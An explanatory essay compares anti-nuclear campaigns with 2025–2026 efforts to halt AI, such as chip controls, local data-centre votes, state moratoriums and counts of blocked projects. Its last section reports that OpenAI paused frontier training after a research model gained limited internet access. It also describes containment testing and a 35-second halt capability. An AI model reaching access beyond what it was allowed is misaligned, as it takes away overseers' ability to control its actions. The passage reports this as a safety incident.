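The nuclear cases do not resolve this, because each country could decide for itself. Austria could keep its own reactor shut and buy electricity from neighbours that ran nuclear plants. Harrison cites Germany, which closed its last reactors during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as evidence that countries do not always give in to strategic pressure. But those reactors supplied about 5% of the country's electricity, and closing them did not give any rival a lead.

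National decisions are also less useful against some of the dangers people fear from AI. A country that closes half its nuclear stations roughly halves the waste it produces, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. AI Impacts therefore concedes that restraining AI as successfully as people restrained nuclear power might not be enough. France still gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and the equivalent for AI could be one country that continues to build it.

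Those who think a halt is possible reply that very few companies can supply the necessary equipment. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of computers, and in The Guardian Lovely describes the industry that makes their chips as "absurdly monopolistic". Governments could order cloud computing companies to stop training runs that break safety rules, and could limit the rules to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run. Uranium and reactor parts also came from a limited number of suppliers, but campaigners in Austria and Germany never needed to control those suppliers because they only wanted to stop reactors in their own countries.

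Amodei relies on the same bottleneck. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and the machines that make them, which he thinks could hold those countries back for a few years. Democracies could then use the lead to build AI more carefully. This brings him closer to pause supporters than the word "untenable" suggests. If chip controls can delay rivals by a few years, a government could use some of that time to stop development altogether. He also says there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in export controls. His stronger point is that the lead would be temporary, because he expects rivals to make their own chips eventually. American policymakers have also largely rejected the controls he proposes.

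Anyone can see a nuclear station being built, but a data centre that trains a new AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. Even perfect control of chips would not solve this problem. Sales records could show who owns enough chips to train a frontier model, but inspectors would still have to find out what the owners were doing with them.

Fear of rivals can also produce the race that people fear. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that experts' disagreement over whether AI will transform society is mostly about history and the pace of technological change, not technical facts. People who think the transformation is certain have a strong reason to develop the technology first. Lovely gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. Today's rivalry could still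 be real, but governments may be reacting to predictions as much as to what their rivals have done.

### Promises that governments cannot check

Officials have heard from the people who sell AI that it will earn trillions of dollars, but they do not know that it will. Quartz made a related complaint about Amodei's essay, saying that it warns about the money at stake while Amodei is "helping lead" the gold rush. Governments hear large promises about many technologies and discount most of them. A minister who expects AI to add a little to economic growth has much less reason to protect it than one who expects it to take over a quarter of all work.

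In the 1970s, by contrast, governments believed the inflated forecasts for nuclear power and backed reactors that they might not have needed. Opponents made more progress as the forecasts fell. Doubt about AI's value could help its opponents in the same way, but only while the doubt lasts. If the revenue arrives, it will be evidence of AI's value that doesn't depend on companies' claims.

Governments have goals other than growth, and Lovely lists employment, social stability and, "occasionally, democracy" in The Guardian. The nuclear record supports him. Kreisky put a finished reactor at risk because he did not want his party to take all the blame for it. Merkel suspended an extension worth tens of billions of euros within days of an accident abroad, then ended it permanently that summer.

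Amodei calls the money a "trap" because it makes even the simplest restrictions on AI hard to pass. But in the same essay he praises legislators who passed the first American state laws on AI safety against the industry's political momentum. Those laws show that some restrictions can pass, though they are mild, exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and fall far short of a halt.

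### Whether giving up nuclear power was a mistake

Many people who think nuclear power is a real precedent also think it is a bad one to follow. AI Impacts calls public support for the present system of nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken". It uses figures of 25 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power, so coal causes about 800 times as many deaths for the same amount of electricity. Geoffrey Miller, who broadly supports nuclear power, commented under Harrison's review that he had first wondered why anyone should learn from protesters with the wrong goals, but then decided that one could copy their methods without sharing their aims.

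Even if rejecting nuclear power was a mistake, it can still be good evidence of what a movement is able to do. If nuclear power was safe and valuable, the public gave up a great deal, which counts against the claim that movements can stop only technologies with little commercial value. A critic cannot say both that protesters did terrible economic damage and that they only stopped reactors nobody wanted, unless the two statements refer to different reactors.

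As a guide to policy, though, the precedent is worrying. Regulators get the blame when something they approve goes wrong, but little credit when it proves useful, and nobody holds them responsible for the benefits lost when they refuse something. AI Impacts thinks this is one reason they could block technologies worth billions of dollars. It also argues that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. A frightening accident with AI could lead to an equally broad reaction that shuts down unrelated medical systems.

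How much the nuclear precedent matters depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, and the history of reactors cannot settle that. Caution that was excessive for nuclear power might be sensible for AI. Researchers can estimate deaths from nuclear power because reactors have run for decades, but they have no such record for AI systems more capable than people. Lovely writes in The Guardian that the heads of the leading AI companies consider human extinction from AI a real possibility, which the managers of Zwentendorf would probably not have said about their reactor.

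The German closures also show that a movement can succeed and still do harm, because coal replaced some of the electricity the reactors had produced. Amodei fears that the public backlash against AI is heading the same way. He thinks much of it concerns false problems, such as how much water data centres use, and that banning data centres would not address the real dangers. He is not a neutral judge, since his company needs data centres. But a ban in one town might also do harm, by moving a project to a place with weaker rules.

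## Attempts to halt AI projects in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 opponents of AI had helped to stop dozens of American data centres, but there is no public sign that they had halted the development of a frontier model. Data centres train and run AI models, but they also do other work, such as web search and video streaming. In the United States a developer often needs the local council to rezone the land and usually hopes for tax incentives. Residents can therefore put pressure on a project by lobbying the council, going to court or collecting signatures for a public vote, but they have no comparable way to influence what a company trains in the data centre.

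Supporters of data centers promise economic growth, jobs and a broader tax base, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government (Scott, 2026). Opponents worry about how much water, electricity and land the centers use, and about noise from cooling systems and generators, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* in Newsweek (Trapnell, 2026).

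### Forty-seven local votes

American voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres between January and November 2026, and majorities favoured limits in 46 of them. Six of the votes took place before the midterm elections on 3 November, and 41 took place that day. Bonatesta (2026) sorts the November measures by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

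| What voters did on 3 November 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban on data centres | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter consent or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved an advisory statement against data centres | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards a data centre | 6 |
| Rejected an advisory statement in favour of data centres | 7 |
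| Rejected extra checks on large projects | 1 |

Twenty of the 41 results were bans or moratoriums and nine were only advisory. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the results by writing that every place except one either banned construction or halted all its planned facilities. Opposition was still clearly strong, and Mahoney puts the overall vote against data centres at 77%. In an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% told the city council not to approve data centres for AI, and the figure was at least 74% in four townships elsewhere in the state (Miller 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

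Data centre opponents won 46 of 47 votes, while opponents of nuclear power won only seven of the 24 compared earlier. This makes the data centre movement look far stronger, but part of the gap comes from what was on the ballot. The data centre votes were local and concerned new development, and none proposed shutting down a data centre that was already running. Opponents of nuclear power also did better against new reactors than against working ones. By Mahoney's count, citizens started more than half of the data centre measures, presumably in places where many people were already angry.

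Ohio held 21 of the 41 November votes. It already has more than 200 data centres, and 71% of Ohioans in an October poll wanted a temporary ban on building more. Campaigners there had also proposed a statewide ban on data centres that need 25 megawatts or more. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, thought this might set a precedent for the other states that allow citizens' initiatives. But all of November's votes were local, and by August Ballotpedia (2026) knew of only two statewide measures on data centres that had been introduced.

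Three more local votes were due in December. Two were in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data centres, and the third was in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

### What happened to the projects

A large majority vote against data centres did not necessarily stop a project. The table lists four votes where the fate of a particular project is reasonably clear.

| Vote in 2026 | Question | Legal force | Result | Project |
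|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin, April | Give residents more power over development incentives | Binding | About two-thirds yes | Oracle's $15 billion campus, still under construction |
| Wrightstown, Wisconsin, August | Support data centres in the village | Advisory | 87% no | Preliminary talks with a developer |
| Janesville, Wisconsin, November | Require a public vote on plans above $450 million at one site | Binding | 62.8% yes | $8 billion data centre, already abandoned |
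| Harwood, North Dakota, November | Require extra checks on large projects | Binding | 75.6% no | Applied Digital's multibillion-dollar site, not affected |

Krawczyk's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) called the Port Washington vote the first test of data centres at the ballot box. Residents won a say over future tax incentives, but construction continued on the campus that had prompted the vote. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and other business groups sued the city to block the measure.

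In Janesville, a group called No Janesville Data Center wanted to stop an $8 billion project at a former General Motors plant. The group needed 3,915 signatures, and the city clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative* (2026). The council put the question on the November ballot. The project collapsed before anyone voted, though the prospect of a vote may have put the developer off. The rule now applies to any project worth over $450 million on that land, including a factory or housing.

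Business groups had campaigned against the Janesville measure, arguing that the site had been empty for two decades, already needed $30 million of environmental cleanup, and would be harder to sell if voters could reject any large plan for it. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) quotes the Milwaukee association's warning that uncertainty "can cause investment to move elsewhere", though opponents of the data centre might have intended that effect.

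Harwood was the only place where the side that wanted limits lost, by 325 votes to 105. The council had rezoned 320 acres for Applied Digital in September 2025, and the measure would have applied only to later projects. The headline of Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, overstates what the town decided. Greenwood reports that the mayor, who opposed the measure, also objected to treating it as a vote on data centres, because it would have covered other businesses and cost a small city too much to administer.

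In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban on data centres, the first in California. Baustin (2026) wrote in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* that the organisers hoped other cities would copy it. One other Californian community did so in November.

Councils can also refuse a project without a public vote. The Wisconsin village of DeForest turned down a $12 billion data centre although the developer had promised a broader package of local spending and safeguards than any before it, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026). The commercial-value claim implies that a rich industry can buy consent, but in DeForest the developer's offer was not enough.

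### State moratoriums

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing those that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. Officials will use the pause to study data centres' effects on the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals. It lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The order halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

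The order is part of a package that would also review tax incentives for developers and require them to contribute to grid upgrades. None of this is about the risks of AI itself, and a data centre that met the state's concerns about power and water could presumably go ahead afterwards. A governor can also withdraw an executive order more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

Maine nearly acted first when its legislators approved a moratorium bill, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState thinks the veto encouraged communities across the country to turn to ballot measures instead. Three communities in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums in November.

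Lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres by July, but Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that most of the restrictions in force were municipal. Some of these are no longer prompted by a particular project. Cleveland's council, for example, approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centres, and other governments from Alaska to Florida have acted before a developer applied, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

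There is no national moratorium. Some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for one in November, according to Planetizen, a news site for urban planners. President Trump has defended the industry (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*, Associated Press). He said that communities that oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

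### How much opponents have blocked

At least three organisations count blocked projects, and they do not count the same thing.

| Source of the count | Period | Counts projects that opponents | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
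| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Stopped | – | Over $260 billion |

The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* reports a record first quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its figures for the second quarter, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives its total for 2025. According to these figures, opponents disrupted 120 projects worth $198 billion in the first six months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But Data Center Watch counts a project that opens three months late the same way as one that never opens. It also sells the project-level data behind its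 totals, so outsiders cannot easily check how it decided that opposition was responsible for a disruption.

Relae counts only projects that stopped after community opposition. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) divides Relae's 16 cases into seven formal denials by local governments, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers. There were seven cases in the same quarter of 2025. The eleven denials and bans are good evidence that authorities stopped projects. Developers who withdrew may have had other reasons, such as trouble getting electricity or finance, and may find opposition a convenient explanation.

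Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest total, which its research service, Heatmap Pro, compiled from public records and financial information. This is the best single figure for 2026 because it covers most of the year and excludes projects that were only delayed. However, it is hard to reconcile with Relae's count. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts Relae's total for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion, since Relae found $64 billion in a single quarter. Even with that correction, Relae counted about as much in nearly three years as Heatmap did in nine months.

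These are all announced investments, and developers do not always build what they announce. The totals also do not measure losses, because developers would have spent much of the money on chips and other equipment that they can install at a different site.

Construction has meanwhile reached a record. A survey by the property firm CBRE found 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the main American markets in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% vacant (Vincent, 2026). Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the place with the most capacity under construction. The blocked projects have therefore not stopped the industry from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

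### A blocked data centre and Zwentendorf

Like the reactor at Zwentendorf, each of these data centres was one large project on one site, with strong backers and opponents who had far less money. Both kinds of vote mixed several questions. Some Austrians used the referendum to vote against Chancellor Kreisky, and many Americans who voted against a data centre were thinking of their electricity bills. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Stephanie Justice, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Schulz that voters were also tired of learning about projects long after the decisions had been made.

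These motives affect whether the votes could be a first step towards stopping AI. Someone who objects only to noise has no reason to oppose a data centre in another state, and a company could satisfy someone who fears higher bills by paying for its own power station. A poll that Miller cites found that more than half of midterm voters considered "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many were worried about AI.

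The cost of stopping was also very different. Zwentendorf's owners had a finished reactor, and nobody could move it. The developers in Janesville and DeForest had not built anything. What such a company loses is roughly:

loss = extra cost of the next-best site + profit lost while it waits

Suppose the developer of a blocked $12 billion data centre moves the project to another site, where it costs 5% more to build and opens a year later, and the delay loses the developer $1 billion in profit. The total loss is $1.6 billion, or about 13% of the $12 billion that would appear in a count of blocked projects. Port Washington is closer to the Austrian case because construction had already started there, but the vote did not stop that campus.

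Austria also banned nuclear power nationwide soon after the referendum, whereas a town can ban only what happens on its own land. Its residents can still use AI systems that run elsewhere, much as Austrians import electricity from countries with reactors. If the company builds its data center in the next county instead, the town avoids the noise, but the amount of AI in the world stays the same.

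This argument gets weaker as more places refuse. One blocked site is a nuisance to a large company, but if most suitable towns refuse, the next-best site becomes expensive or takes years to find. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states by March 2026, more than twice as many groups as at the end of 2025. Vincent lists local approval, along with electricity and fibre-optic connections, among the limits on where companies can now build. Because there is almost no spare capacity, a delay probably does leave AI companies with less computing power. American opponents of nuclear power similarly made reactors slower to build and more expensive before any government gave up nuclear power.

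Developers could also build abroad or reverse some of their losses at home. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have begun to fight back and are winning some cases.

### The call to ask the public about superintelligence

None of the 47 votes was on whether anyone should build more capable AI. No country appears to have held a national vote on frontier AI or passed a binding law that forbids companies to develop it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a law. It bans certain uses, such as social scoring by governments, and lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. Companies may still train such models if they follow the rules.

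The most prominent proposal to give the public a say came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

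The ban could end only if both conditions were met, so public enthusiasm would not be enough while scientists still disagreed. Today's models could stay in use, and companies could presumably keep developing specialised systems. The nuclear equivalent would be a moratorium on new reactors of one particularly powerful type.

The statement is only about thirty words long and leaves the difficult questions unanswered. Governments would have to decide which training runs might lead to superintelligence and find a way to detect them before they finished. Somebody would have to judge when scientists agreed. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a series of opinion polls, and it is unclear whether every country would have to consent or only the one where the company works. Swedish opinion turned against reactors after the Three Mile Island accident and began to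 turn back within a couple of months, so the result of a single vote on AI might mostly reflect recent news.

The proposal would also require supporters of superintelligence to win public backing before they could go ahead. The burden usually falls on opponents, as in Austria, where opponents of nuclear power needed a majority to keep a reactor shut. California's Proposition 15 and the Swiss initiative of February 1979 tried to put a similar burden on supporters of reactors, and voters rejected both.

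Polls suggest that superintelligence might be less popular with voters than reactors were. In a poll the institute published the same month, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute wanted that answer, and people readily agree to caution when a survey does not mention what they would give up. No government appears to have adopted the proposal.

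### Halts that no movement caused

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

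That halt affected frontier AI far more directly than any of the data centre votes, and it happened without a ballot, lawsuit or new law. A leading company can evidently stop its most valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to start again, and the halt lasted only eleven days. At the 5% discount rate used earlier for longer delays, putting off all future income by eleven days costs about 0.15% of its value. The larger danger was that competitors would gain on OpenAI, but they had little time to do so in eleven days.

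OpenAI's case is closer to the 1985 control fault at Rancho Seco than to any nuclear referendum. The utility repaired that fault before restarting the reactor, and OpenAI likewise treated its problem as a fault to fix. It resumed frontier training without live internet access. Its strongest models now continually test the barriers that contain them, and it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

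Regulators have also stopped AI services from operating in their own countries. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. The authority could act within days because it already had powers under privacy law. DeepSeek continued developing its models in China.
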